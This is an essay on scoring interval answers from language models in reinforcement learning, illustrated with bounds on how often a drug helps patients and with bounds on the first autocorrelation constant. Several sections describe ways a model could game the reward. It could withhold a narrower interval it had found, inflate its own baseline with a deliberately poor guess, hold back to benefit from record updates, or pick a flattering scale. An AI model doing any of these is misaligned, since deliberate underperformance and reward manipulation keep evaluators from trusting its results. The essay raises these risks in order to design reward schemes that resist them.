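# Rewarding narrower verified intervals when the narrowest possible width is unknown

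## Verified intervals and their possible widths

For some quantities, the available evidence can establish a range but not an exact value. One example is the number of patients who recovered because of a drug. Others are certain mathematical constants, which mathematicians can prove lie between two numbers without knowing exactly where. A good answer to a question about such a quantity is an interval, together with a proof that the quantity lies within it.

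Language models now produce answers of this kind. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each answer and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. If every correct interval got the same score, "between 0% and 100%" would get full marks on any question about a percentage. Part of the reward, the *width bonus*, therefore has to grow as the interval gets narrower. How fast it should grow depends on how much narrower the interval could have been, which the evaluator (whoever sets the reward) usually does not know.

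A *valid interval* contains every value of the quantity that is compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. This is stricter than containing the true value: a lucky guess may contain the truth and still leave out other values that the data allow. The *certificate* is the proof, calculation or constructed object that lets a checker confirm that an interval is valid. Three widths then matter. The *sharp width* is the width of the narrowest valid interval. The *reachable width* is the narrowest that a given model can certify within its budget of time and computation, and it is never below the sharp width. The *submitted width* is the width of the interval the model hands in. The distance between the last and the first splits in two:

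submitted − sharp = (reachable − sharp) + (submitted − reachable)

The first bracket is the narrowing the model cannot achieve, and the second is the narrowing it could have achieved but did not submit. When the evaluator would have accepted the narrower interval, a positive second bracket is called *withholding*. The term applies here regardless of motive, so a model that simply stops searching early is also withholding. The evaluator sees the submitted width and the certificate, but not the size of either bracket.

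### How often a drug makes the difference

Suppose we want to know what share of patients with some illness would recover with a drug but not without it. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to learn causes from data, call this share the probability of necessity and sufficiency. In a randomised trial, 49% of the patients who got the drug recovered, as did 21% of those who did not get it. In records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take it, 27% took the drug and recovered, 3% took it and did not recover, 3% declined it and recovered, and 67% declined it and did not recover. We treat all six figures as exact shares of one population, so there is no sampling error.

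Every patient belongs to one of four types. Some recover either way, some only with the drug (the helped), some only without it (the harmed), and some not at all. We cannot tell a patient's type from the records, because each patient either takes the drug or does not. As Ji, Lei and Spector (2026) explain in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects*, even a randomised experiment shows at most one of the two outcomes per subject, so how the two outcomes are related within a person remains unknown. The 21% who recover without the drug may all be among the 49% who recover with it, or some of them may not. Statisticians use the term *partial identification* when data narrow a quantity to a range but do not determine its exact value.

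The interval for the share of patients the drug helps can be narrowed in steps. A share lies between 0 and 1, so [0, 1] is valid before anyone looks at the data. Everyone the drug helps would recover with it, and only 49% of patients would, so the interval narrows to [0, 0.49]. That 49% consists of patients who recover either way and those the drug helps, while the 21% who would recover without the drug consists of patients who recover either way and those it harms. The share helped therefore exceeds the share harmed by 0.28. Since the share harmed cannot be negative, the interval becomes [0.28, 0.49].

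The share of patients the drug harms is still unknown, but the records of free choice limit it. Harmed patients who took the drug are among the 3% who took it and stayed ill, and harmed patients who declined it are among the 3% who declined it and recovered. At most 6% are therefore harmed, so the share helped is at most 0.28 + 0.06 = 0.34, and the interval is [0.28, 0.34]. The four widths are 1, 0.49, 0.21 and 0.06.

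Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out the general formulas in 2000, and Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, restate them. Write p₁ and p₀ for the recovery rates with and without the drug in the trial, and r for the overall recovery rate among patients who chose for themselves, here 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30. Then:

lower end = max(0, p₁ − p₀, r − p₀, p₁ − r) = max(0, 0.28, 0.09, 0.19) = 0.28

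upper end = min(p₁, 1 − p₀, A, p₁ − p₀ + B) = min(0.49, 0.79, 0.94, 0.34) = 0.34

A is the share who took the drug and recovered plus the share who declined it and did not recover (0.27 + 0.67). B is the sum of the other two shares (0.03 + 0.03).

Each of these steps can be checked without knowing whether a later one will narrow the interval further. To accept [0.28, 0.49], a checker needs only one subtraction and the fact that a share is never negative. The proof holds whether or not other records would lower the upper end. The same is true of the last interval, whose upper end has a short certificate. It gives each patient a tally: plus one if they would recover with the drug, minus one if they would recover without it, plus one if they took it and stayed ill, and plus one if they declined it and got well. There are eight kinds of patient (four types, each taking or declining the drug).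 The tally is 0 or 1 for all eight, and it is 1 for everyone the drug helps. The average tally is therefore at least the share helped, and it equals 0.49 − 0.21 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.34. The checker does eight small sums and doesn't need to know how the four weights were found or whether others would give a smaller total.

Showing that [0.28, 0.34] is sharp requires a different argument, using two hypothetical populations that both reproduce all six figures, one where the estimated quantity is 0.28 and one where it is 0.34.

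| Type of patient | Fewest helped: took drug | Fewest helped: declined | Most helped: took drug | Most helped: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Recovers only without it | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Recovers neither way | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.45 |

The drug helps 28% of the first population and 34% of the second. Mixtures of the two populations can give any percentage in between, so every valid interval must contain the range from 28% to 34%.

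The truth about the drug can't be observed later, either. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's temperature as an interval can check it against a thermometer tomorrow, but checking an interval for the drug would require watching the same patient, on the same occasion, both take it and go without. A trial ten times the size would only make the six percentages more precise, and both populations in the table already match those exactly, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

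Other kinds of information can shrink the range. Ji and colleagues show that covariates (facts about patients recorded before treatment, such as age) can narrow it a good deal. Assuming that the drug never harms anyone reduces the range to a single value, with the share helped exactly 0.28. But the econometrician Charles Manski, whom Ji and colleagues cite, made it a principle that stronger assumptions make conclusions narrower and less credible. A new assumption or dataset also changes which values count as compatible, so the result is a new question with its own sharp width.

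### Why the evaluator does not know the sharp width

Whether an interval is sharp therefore depends on the data and assumptions used. With the trial alone, the narrowest possible interval is [0.28, 0.49]. With the records of free choice alone, it is [0, 0.94], which is close to useless, and the 0.06 needs both. *Adding covariates to bounds* (Jonzon, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines validity and sharpness formally. A lower bound is valid if it never exceeds the quantity in any population that the assumptions permit. It is sharp if, whatever the observed data, some permitted population matches those data and brings the quantity as close to the bound as one likes. Proving that a bound is valid does not prove that it is sharp.

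Maringgele and Etesami's figures suggest that an evaluator can't guess the sharp width from the type of question. They take the same question with different records (0.2 took the treatment and had the outcome, 0.1 took it and did not, 0.3 declined and had it, 0.4 declined and did not), and the records alone give a width of 0.6. When they add the treated arm of a trial, the sharp width ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 depending on the recovery rate in that arm, even though the question and the kind of data stay the same.

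An evaluator can sometimes compute the sharp width. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) defines the best interval as running from the smallest to the largest value of the quantity over all causal models that reproduce the data and respect the assumptions. In the drug example, a model consists of the eight shares in one of the table's two populations, and finding the extremes is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Bellot gives conditions under which larger causal questions also reduce to one linear program, so an evaluator can compute the sharp width for those too. Outside those conditions, the problem involves products of unknowns and grows very quickly. A yes-or-no variable that depends on one other such variable can respond in 4 ways. If it depends on three, it can respond in 256 ways, and if it depends on five, in over four billion. Bellot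 describes the general problem as often intractable.

Experts can also think a bound is sharp when it is not. One of Jonzon and colleagues' examples can be retold with a lottery for access to a drug. Half the patients win, and all the winners take the drug and recover. The losers all go without it and also recover. Looking only at the losers, the drug might have prevented all of them from recovering if they had taken it, so the lower bound on its effect on the recovery rate is −1. Looking only at the winners, the lower bound is 0, because they all recovered with the drug. Each bound is sharp for its own group, and their average, −0.5, is a valid bound for all patients. But the lottery was random, so the drug's effect is the same in both groups and cannot be below 0 in either. Somebody who submitted −0.5 could prove it correctly from two sharp bounds, but it would still be 0.5 below the sharp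 bound for all patients.

Ji and colleagues built a statistical method in which the analyst's skill affects an interval's width but not its validity. The analyst supplies a working guess at how outcomes depend on covariates, and the method turns it into bounds. In a randomised experiment, the confidence bounds stay valid in large samples however bad the guess is. A bad guess makes them wider, and a good enough one brings them to the sharp interval.

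An evaluator cannot tell from a submitted interval alone whether the model was unable to find a narrower one or withheld it. Suppose three models submit [0, 0.49] for the drug question, with the same one-line certificate. The first found nothing narrower. The second found [0.28, 0.49] and the third found [0.28, 0.34], but both withheld them. Each submission is 0.43 wider than the sharp interval. This excess is due entirely to inability for the first model and entirely to withholding for the third. For the second, 0.15 is due to inability and 0.28 to withholding. The evaluator sees three identical submissions and, without Tian and Pearl's formulas, does not know that the excess is 0.43.

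### The first autocorrelation constant

Models have been competing to narrow intervals in mathematics, and one example used again later is the interval for the first autocorrelation constant, C. The constant concerns functions f that are never negative and are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. The autoconvolution of f at a point t is the integral of f(t − x)·f(x) over all x, which measures how f overlaps with a mirrored and shifted copy of itself. C is the largest number such that, for every such f, the peak of the autoconvolution divided by the square of the area under f is at least C. According to *Grokability in five inequalities* (2026), finding C amounts to solving a problem in number theory, which is to find how large a set of whole numbers can be, asymptotically, when no number is the sum of two members in more than g ways.

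An upper bound on C needs only one function. If f has ratio 1.6, then C is at most 1.6, however f was found. For a function made of n steps of equal width, the ratio takes a finite calculation, which multiplies every height by every height, including itself, and adds the products whose positions have the same sum. The ratio is 2n times the largest of these totals, divided by the square of the sum of the heights. A flat function has ratio 2. Two steps of heights 2 and 1 give totals of 4, 4 and 1, so the ratio is 4 × 4 / 9, or about 1.78. This proves that C ≤ 1.78 but doesn't indicate whether a smaller upper bound is possible.

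The record-setting functions have the same form with many more steps. Until early 2025 the best upper bound was 1.50973, according to *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026). AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the ones that score well, lowered it to 1.5053 and then to 1.50317. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, reached 1.503133 with a much smaller model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* then reported 1.50286, from a function of 30,000 pieces. The lowest figure so far is 1.502745, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* by letting a model keep written notes on its earlier attempts. The programs that scored these attempts computed a ratio and compared it with other ratios, without using C.

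Lower bounds are harder to prove because they must hold for every admissible function. A bound of 1 is easy, since the autoconvolution spreads an area equal to the square of f's area over an interval of length 1, so its peak is at least that high. Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, raised the bound from 1.28 to 1.2937 by replacing the problem with an easier one that allows every admissible function and some inadmissible candidates. The minimum over this larger set cannot be higher than the original minimum, so it is a valid lower bound. Adding true conditions that exclude inadmissible candidates can raise it. One AI agent proposed conditions, a second tried to refute them, and a person reviewed those that survived. The certificate for the final bound is a list of weights, much like the drug tally, that a checker can verify without trusting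 or rerunning the software that found it.

So C lies in [1.2937, 1.502745], an interval of width 0.209. This is the current *record*, the narrowest valid interval submitted so far. Since early 2025, the long series of improved upper bounds has lowered the upper end by 0.007, while Kim and Pilanci's result alone raised the lower end by nearly twice as much.

C differs from the drug example because its definition fixes it completely, so only one value is possible and the sharp width is zero. A future theorem could establish that value, whereas data from future patients could not establish the share helped. Until then, knowing that the sharp width is zero is of little use to an evaluator. A model that lowers only the upper end can remove at most the distance from 1.502745 down to C, which could be nearly all of the interval's 0.209 width or almost none of it.

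The old lower bound of 1.28 shows that even a sound method can stop short of the sharp bound. Alexander Cloninger and Stefan Steinerberger proved it in *On suprema of autoconvolutions with an application to Sidon sets* (2017). They wrote that their approach should be able to prove bounds arbitrarily close to the sharp one, but they stopped at 1.28 because the computation took too long. Checking every line of their proof would have confirmed that C is at least 1.28, but it would not have shown that the bound could be raised by 0.0137, as Kim and Pilanci later did.

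## Choosing a reference width

An interval of width 0.21 for the drug question removes most of the uncertainty about a share that could have been anything from 0 to 1, but it is still 3.5 times as wide as the sharp interval. Whether it deserves a large bonus depends on the *reference width*, the width the evaluator compares it to. The evaluator can choose from five candidate reference widths, or use none and reward the raw width.

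The table applies all six options to the four answers from the drug example. The submitted width is w. The trivial interval, which is valid without any data, has width W = 1. The standard method, the formula that uses the trial alone, gives width S = 0.21. The record B is also 0.21. The certified floor F is 0.03, and the estimate E of the sharp width is an invented 0.10.

| Reference | Bonus | [0, 1] | [0, 0.49] | [0.28, 0.49] | [0.28, 0.34] |
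|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −w | −1 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| Trivial interval | 1 − w/W | 0 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Standard method | 1 − w/S | −3.76 | −1.33 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Record | B/w | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Certified floor | (W − w)/(W − F) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Estimated sharp width | (W − w)/(W − E), at most 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1 |

An evaluator could make any of these simple formulas steeper or flatter (see the next section). All six rank the four answers in the same order, so the choice of formula doesn't affect a training method that uses only the ranking of answers to the same question. The choice does affect the size of the reward gaps between answers and how much weight each question gets relative to others.

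### Raw width

Without a reference width, the evaluator only has to subtract one end of the interval from the other. Maringgele and Etesami score experiments this way. In their example, existing records leave an interval of width 0.6 for the share of people a treatment helps. Running either the treated or the untreated arm of a trial guarantees a width of at most 0.5 whatever the result, and running both guarantees at most 0.4. Each option's score is the guaranteed reduction from 0.6, so either arm alone scores 0.1 and both together score 0.2. This works because all the scores concern the same question and use the same unit.

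A model in training answers many questions with different units. Stating the drug answers as percentages multiplies every width, and so every difference in reward, by 100. If another question asks for a cost in dollars, narrowing an interval of width 5,000 by 10% earns 500, more than any improvement on the drug question can earn in either unit. By contrast, the latest improvement in the upper bound on the autocorrelation constant C, from 1.50286 to 1.502745, earns 0.000115. That is less than a thousandth of the reward for narrowing [0.28, 0.49] to [0.28, 0.34], which takes one line of arithmetic once the formula is known.

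### The trivial interval

Dividing by the width of the trivial interval cancels the units, so the four drug answers remove 0, 51, 79 and 94% of the width whether the model states them as shares or as percentages. The evaluator only needs to know the range of values the quantity could take, which for a share is obviously 0 to 1.

But easy steps earn most of the bonus. Reading one recovery rate off the trial earns the first 51 points, while combining the trial with the records of free choice earns the last 15. The imbalance is far worse for C. Suppose we start from [1, 2], which the simple area argument and the flat function give. The best interval in early 2025, [1.28, 1.50973], earns 0.770 and the current one earns 0.791, so all the improvements since then, at both ends, together add about two points out of a hundred.

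A perfect answer can also earn a reward of 0. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) simulates a study in which researchers encourage some people to take a treatment and not everyone complies. The paper bounds the treatment's average effect on everyone and its average effect on the people who take it only when encouraged. Both effects could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. If the encouragement does not directly affect the outcome, the sharp interval is [−0.55, −0.15] for the first effect but still [−1, 1] for the second. Two perfect answers from the same data and assumptions therefore earn 0.8 and 0. An evaluator who sees the 0 can't tell whether the model found the sharp interval or did no work.

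For many quantities the trivial interval is infinite. This happens even in the drug question if we ask how many patients a doctor must treat for the drug to help one of them. That number is 1 divided by the share helped, so a share between 0 and 1 becomes a number between 1 and infinity. Any finite width divided by an infinite one is zero, so every finite interval gets the full bonus of 1, whether its width is 2 or 2 million.

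*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) faces a similar problem. In this benchmark, AI agents rewrite the training algorithms of ten research repositories, and the scoring scale for each task starts at the result of an uninformed model. For two of the ten tasks, that result is infinitely bad. The general scoring formula is then undefined for anything worse than the repository's own algorithm, yet the reported scores still fall gradually. On a task where the original algorithm got 65.8 and lower is better, results of 68.3 and 69.9 scored 0.096 and 0.094, which fits the formula 0.1 × 65.8 / result. The same approach works for intervals, because for any finite reference width R, the ratio R/w falls towards zero as the width w grows, so the evaluator doesn't need to assign a finite width to the trivial interval.

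### The width from a standard method

A finite R can come from a method that anyone could run. Some such methods need almost no computation. Bellot uses a bound by Manski on how often an outcome would occur if everybody got a treatment, and the width of that bound is the share of people who did not get the treatment. In the drug records, 30% of patients took the drug, and 27% took it and recovered. The other 70% might all have recovered with it or might all have stayed ill, so the recovery rate if everyone took it lies in [0.27, 0.97]. A bonus measured from such a width rewards only the narrowing beyond what the routine method achieves, and changing the units does not affect it.

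Answers worse than the method get a negative bonus. Raising negative bonuses to zero would give an answer slightly worse than the method the same bonus as one that is far worse. Chi and colleagues avoid this by mapping results below their baseline to scores from 0 to 0.1 and results above it to scores from 0.1 to 1. In their experiments, 124 of 290 attempts fell below the baseline, so a cut-off would have erased the differences among them.

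A harder problem is that the evaluator does not know how far the standard method's interval can be narrowed. If the trial is the only data, 0.21 is already the sharp width, so even the best possible answer earns zero. In another simulation by Duarte and colleagues, some treatments and outcomes are missing from the data. There, Manski's bounds on the average effect, which come from the same family of methods, are [−0.72, 0.40], a width of 1.12, but the sharp answer is the single value −0.25.

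The standard method must also use the same assumptions as the question. Bellot gives an example with a randomised offer of enrolment in a programme. If we assume that the offer affects the outcome only through enrolment and shares no hidden cause with it, the sharp width is 0.333. If we know only the order in which the variables occur, it is 0.551. An evaluator who included the assumption about the offer in the question but not in the standard method would give a model a bonus of 0.40 merely for using the assumption it was given.

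The problem is worse if the model can influence the baseline. In the method of Ji and colleagues, described in the previous section, a poor working guess widens the bounds without making them invalid, which is useful in statistics. But if the evaluator lets the model supply the guess and uses the resulting width as the reference, a bad guess raises the bonus, and a checker finds nothing false. For example, if the model raises the baseline from 0.21 to 0.49, its bonus for [0.28, 0.34] rises from 0.71 to 0.88. Using the model's own first answer as the baseline has the same flaw. Chi and colleagues prevent agents from influencing the baseline by running the original code themselves, on the same hardware and with the same time limit, and scoring it with a program they finalized before the first run. An evaluator of intervals could likewise run the standard method without any input from the model.

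### The record

To use the record as the reference width, the evaluator keeps a list of valid submissions and compares each new one with the narrowest. If the record width is 0.21, the answer [0.28, 0.34] is 3.5 times narrower, and this ratio is the same in any unit. The first submission has no earlier record, so the evaluator needs some other width to start from.

A record depends on how hard people have already tried to improve it. On C, where several research teams have competed, the latest improvement makes the interval only 1.0006 times narrower. On a question nobody has studied, an afternoon's work may make it 100 times narrower. If the evaluator updates the record after every improvement, [0.28, 0.34] earns 3.5 the first time and 1 the second. This can reward a model for holding back, as a later section shows. Freezing the record before training avoids that problem, but the frozen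 record is then another baseline, and we don't know how much narrower the interval could be.

Ratios also fail when the sharp width is zero. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, describe a drug trial with almost the same figures as ours. Among women, 48.9% recover with the drug and 21% without, so the trial alone puts the share helped by the drug in [0.279, 0.489], again of width 0.21. In a later survey, 70% of women had chosen the drug. Of these, 27% recovered, as did 70% of the women who avoided it. Adding these records lowers the upper end to 0.279, the same as the lower end, so the share helped is known exactly. Mueller and Pearl chose the numbers to make this happen, but an evaluator could not tell from the question alone that it will. A model that finds the exact answer gets 0.21/0, an infinite reward. Even an interval that was only very narrow would get a reward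 large enough to outweigh all the others in the same round of training.

The usual fix is to treat every width below some threshold as equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, the exact answer earns 210. But the threshold has a unit, so if the model states its answer in percent and the threshold stays at 0.001, the same answer earns 21,000. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to define the threshold as a fraction of another width, such as the trivial one. The bonus 1 − w/W needs no threshold, since an exact answer earns 1.

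### A certified floor

A *certified floor* is a proven lower limit on the width of any valid interval. Unlike the references so far, it limits how much narrower an interval could still become. The distance between any two values compatible with the data is a certified floor, because every valid interval must contain both.

The drug example illustrates this. In the previous section's population, which reproduces all six observed figures, the drug helps 28% of patients. A second population consists of the following shares of all patients.

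| Type of patient | Took drug | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 0.165 | 0.015 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| Recovers only without it | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Recovers neither way | 0.015 | 0.465 |

A checker can verify these numbers by adding them. The first two rows sum to 0.49, the recovery rate with the drug, and the first and third rows sum to 0.21, the rate without it. The share of patients who took the drug and recovered is 0.165 + 0.105 = 0.27, and the other three observed shares also match when computed this way. The drug helps 0.105 + 0.205 = 0.31 of patients in this population.

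Both 0.28 and 0.31 are therefore compatible with everything we know. Every valid interval contains both, so none is narrower than 0.03, and an interval of width 0.21 is at most 0.18 too wide. The true excess is 0.15. The evaluator doesn't know that number, but has proved a limit on it without solving the whole problem. The record gives a limit from the other side. The sharp width lies between the floor and the record:

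F ≤ sharp width ≤ B

w − B ≤ excess width ≤ w − F

If somebody has already submitted a valid interval of width 0.06, an interval of width 0.21 is between 0.15 and 0.18 too wide.

The bonus in the table, (W − w)/(W − F), is also unitless, and it is a lower bound on the fraction of removable width that the model has removed. The removable width is the trivial interval's width, W, minus the sharp width. The sharp width is at least F, so the removable width is at most W − F. For [0.28, 0.49], the bonus is 0.81 and the true fraction is 0.79/0.94, or 0.84.

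Both populations must match *all* the data. Mueller and Pearl give a simple case in which 10% of patients die in each arm of a trial. The drug may do nothing to anybody, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. The share it saves is 0 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, so no valid interval is narrower than 0.10. Now suppose a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug finds that everyone survived, both those who took it and those who avoided it. If the drug did nothing, 10% of these patients would have died as well. The survey therefore rules out the first case, so the share saved is exactly 0.10 and the floor on the width drops to zero. New data can thus make an earlier floor too high, but an interval that was valid before remains valid.

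Letting the rewarded model submit floors as well as intervals is harmless. A higher floor increases its bonus, but the model can raise the floor only by finding two populations that fit the data, and the evaluator learns something from them. However, a floor may be far below the sharp width because nobody searched hard enough for extreme populations, and it is always zero when only one value is possible. For C, no search can produce a positive floor, so the evaluator cannot use one to tell how much of the 0.209 would be hard to remove.

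### Optimality gaps

Mathematical optimization routinely uses pairs of limits like these. Suppose we want the largest share the drug could help. Any population that fits the data gives a *primal* value, and the maximum is at least that high. A *dual* value comes from an easier problem whose answer is never below the maximum. The maximum lies between the two, and their difference is the optimality gap. The tally in the previous section gave a dual value of 0.34 for the upper end, and one of the populations there gave a primal value of 0.34. The gap is therefore zero, which proves that the upper end is sharp. A model that has found only a dual value of 0.49 and a primal value of 0.31 has a gap of 0.18.

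Duarte and colleagues wrote Autobounds, a program that computes such gaps for causal questions about variables with finitely many values. It divides the space of possible causal models into regions. In each region it constructs one linear function that is never below the quantity of interest and another that is never above it. The extremes of linear functions are easy to find, and together they give an outer interval that is certain to be valid. An ordinary search also looks for actual models that fit the data, and their lowest and highest values form an inner interval. If the upper function in a region lies entirely below a value the search has already found, the maximum cannot be there, so the program drops that region from the search for the upper end. It then subdivides the remaining regions and repeats. The outer interval shrinks, the inner one grows, and a user can stop at any time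 and keep the outer one. The inner interval is not a safe answer, because a search that stops early may have missed extreme models.

The program reports how far it might be from sharpness as

ε = (outer width / inner width) − 1

With an outer interval of [0.28, 0.49] and an inner one of [0.28, 0.31], ε is 0.21/0.03 − 1 = 6, so the answer is at most seven times as wide as necessary. If the search then finds the population with 0.34, ε falls to 2.5, which is the true excess because [0.28, 0.34] is the sharp interval. A positive ε does not prove that an interval is too wide, since even the sharp interval has ε = 1 when the search has only reached 0.31.

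If the sharp width is zero, the inner width is also zero, ε never becomes finite, and a program that stopped only when ε was small would run forever. Duarte and colleagues therefore added a second stopping rule, based on an acceptable absolute width for the outer interval. This is the same fix as the threshold for records.

An evaluator can use even an unfinished Autobounds run, taking its outer width as the standard-method reference and its inner width as a certified floor. Bellot's program partialid instead returns an interval with a flag for whether the program has certified it as sharp. In two of his examples the interval is [0, 0.52], but only one carries the flag. A missing flag may therefore mean only that a proof is missing. The evaluator can't tell from it whether the possible excess is 0.01 or 0.5, but can tell from the gap between Autobounds' outer and inner widths. Autobounds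 is slower, however. On six small examples it took between half a second and 25 seconds, while partialid needed at most 14 milliseconds. The general problem grows so fast that the gap may stay wide on large questions.

### Estimating the sharp width

If computing the sharp width takes too long, the evaluator might estimate it. Bellot and Dhir (2026) do this with a neural network in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*. They draw causal models at random, generate data from each, and calculate the true value of the quantity of interest. They then train the network to predict a distribution over that value from the data alone. Where many values fit the data equally well, the distribution stays spread out, and the range it covers approximates the sharp interval.

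They prove that the estimate converges to the sharp interval as the data grow, provided the network has learned the distribution properly, but this doesn't guarantee a sharp interval for a finite dataset. They tested the network on pairs of yes-or-no variables, for which exact formulas exist. Its intervals had an average width of 0.70 with 10 records and 0.63 with 400, compared with 0.92 and 0.63 for an older sampling method. The network took at most 25 milliseconds, while the older method took more than a second. Both methods covered their targets in at least 99% of runs.

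Using a reference width of 0.70 instead of 0.92 can change the reward substantially. Suppose the two methods give exactly these widths on a question whose trivial width is 1. The removable width is then 0.30 by one estimate and 0.08 by the other, so a model that removes 0.05 earns 0.17 under the first and 0.63 under the second.

An estimate can also be wrong in either direction. If it is too wide, as with the 0.10 in the table, a model that reaches width 0.10 gets the full bonus and has no reason to narrow the interval by the remaining 0.04. If it is too narrow, even an interval of the sharp width earns less than the full bonus. No certificate shows which error has occurred. The evaluator can at least confine the estimate to the range between the floor and the record, where the sharp width must lie. With a floor of 0.03 and a record of 0.21, this would raise an estimate of 0.02 to 0.03 but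 leave 0.10 unchanged until somebody submitted a verified interval narrower than that.

### The scale of measurement

AI4AI-Bench combines several of these references in its scoring. On each task, an uninformed model scores 0, the repository's own algorithm scores 0.1, and the optimum scores 1, with linear interpolation between these points. The tasks concern trained models, not intervals, but the evaluator has much the same problem because nobody knows the best result an agent could achieve. Chi and colleagues use the ideal value of each measure as the optimum, whether or not any algorithm can reach it. This is like setting the sharp width to zero on every question.

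On a puzzle-solving task, several agents solved every test puzzle and scored 1. On a task that involves averaging image classifiers, the best agent raised accuracy from 0.686 to 0.701 and scored 0.143. The scale cannot show whether this low score means that the agents missed a much better solution or that there was hardly anything left to gain.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure distance. One task scores a language model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, for which the ideal value is 1. The baseline, the repository's algorithm, gets 53.4, and one submission got 16.2. The submission therefore covered 37.2 of the 52.4 points to the optimum, or 71%. Cross-entropy, another common measure of prediction error, is the natural logarithm of perplexity. On that scale the baseline is 3.98, the submission is 2.79 and the optimum is 0, so the submission covered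 only 30% of the distance. Chi and colleagues chose cross-entropy because it matches the scale they use for related tasks, and the submission scored 0.37. With the same three reference points measured in perplexity, it would have scored 0.74, twice as much.

Switching between perplexity and cross-entropy doesn't change the order of the submissions, but changing the scale of intervals can, because a width depends on two ends and a nonlinear change of scale stretches some parts of the range more than others. Take two valid answers to the drug question, [0.10, 0.34] and [0.28, 0.60]. As shares, their widths are 0.24 and 0.32, so the first is narrower. As the number of patients treated for each one helped, they become roughly [2.9, 10] and [1.7, 3.6], with widths of 7.1 and 1.9, so the second is much narrower. Dividing by a reference width cancels the effect of changing from shares to percentages,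 but not of changing from shares to patients treated. The evaluator has to fix the scale in the question, since a model that could choose it afterwards could pick whichever made its interval look narrower.

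## How steeply the bonus should rise as intervals narrow

A reference width sets the unit of the bonus and the point it is measured from, but it doesn't determine the shape of the bonus curve. In the drug example, the last two steps narrowed the interval from 0.49 to 0.21 and then to 0.06. The table shows the bonus that each of five curves gives for these steps, with the trivial width of 1 as the reference. An evaluator could multiply any of the formulas by a constant, so only the last column, which divides the bonus for the later step by the bonus for the earlier one, can be compared across rows.

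| Bonus | Formula | From 0.49 to 0.21 | From 0.21 to 0.06 | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, squared width | 1 − w² | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Linear | 1 − w | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Power law, cubed reduction | (1 − w)³ | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Logarithmic | ln(1/w) | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocal | 1/w | 2.7 | 11.9 | 4.4 |

Whether a curve has diminishing returns depends on how we measure progress. The step to 0.06 removes less width than the step to 0.21 (0.15 against 0.28), but it shrinks the interval by a larger factor (3.5 against 2.3). If we measure progress by width removed, only the squared-width bonus has diminishing returns. The linear bonus rises by the same amount for each hundredth removed, and the other three rise by more as the interval narrows.

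The comparison changes when returns are measured per halving of the width. The logarithmic bonus rises by 0.69 with every halving. The linear bonus gains half as much with each halving as with the one before, the squared-width bonus a quarter as much, and the reciprocal bonus twice as much. The cubed bonus's gains grow and then shrink, at 0.13, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15 for the first four halvings. So a linear bonus has constant returns per unit of width but diminishing returns per halving. Returns could also be measured per hour of search. Those returns would depend on how hard each step is, which a later section covers.

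A practical advantage of the logarithmic curve, ln(R/w), is that changing the reference width R adds the same amount to every answer's bonus. Narrowing an interval from 0.49 to 0.21 therefore raises the bonus by 0.85 whatever R is. Like the reciprocal, the logarithmic curve needs a threshold for very small widths, but a badly chosen threshold does far less damage. Lowering it from 0.001 to one millionth raises the reward for an exact answer from 6.9 to 13.8 on the logarithmic curve, and from 1,000 to 1,000,000 on the reciprocal one.

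### The value of an interval for a decision

One way to judge what a narrower interval is worth is to look at the decisions people base on it. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that predictions in applied science are a means to good decisions, and that a policy maker can decide sensibly using the whole range of values the data allow, without picking one of them. An evaluator who accepts this could base the bonus on how much the narrower interval improves the decision instead of how much narrower it is.

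Suppose a health service has to choose the share d of patients who get a treatment. The treatment changes the recovery rate by an unknown amount between L, which is negative, and U, which is positive. *Regret* is the amount of recovery lost compared with the best choice for the true effect. If the effect is positive, the service should have treated everybody, and it loses the effect multiplied by the untreated share, which is at most U(1 − d). If the effect is negative, it should have treated nobody, and it loses at most |L|d. Treating more patients lowers the first of these limits and raises the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

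U(1 − d) = |L|d, which gives d = U/(U + |L|)

smallest worst-case regret = U|L|/(U + |L|)

Kido (2023) explains the result this way in *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* and credits it to Manski's 2007 and 2009 papers. For the interval [−0.2, 0.3], the service treats 60% of patients, and its worst-case regret is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12 lost recoveries per 100 patients. The regret is zero if the interval lies entirely above zero, where treating everybody is certainly right, or entirely below zero, where treating nobody is.

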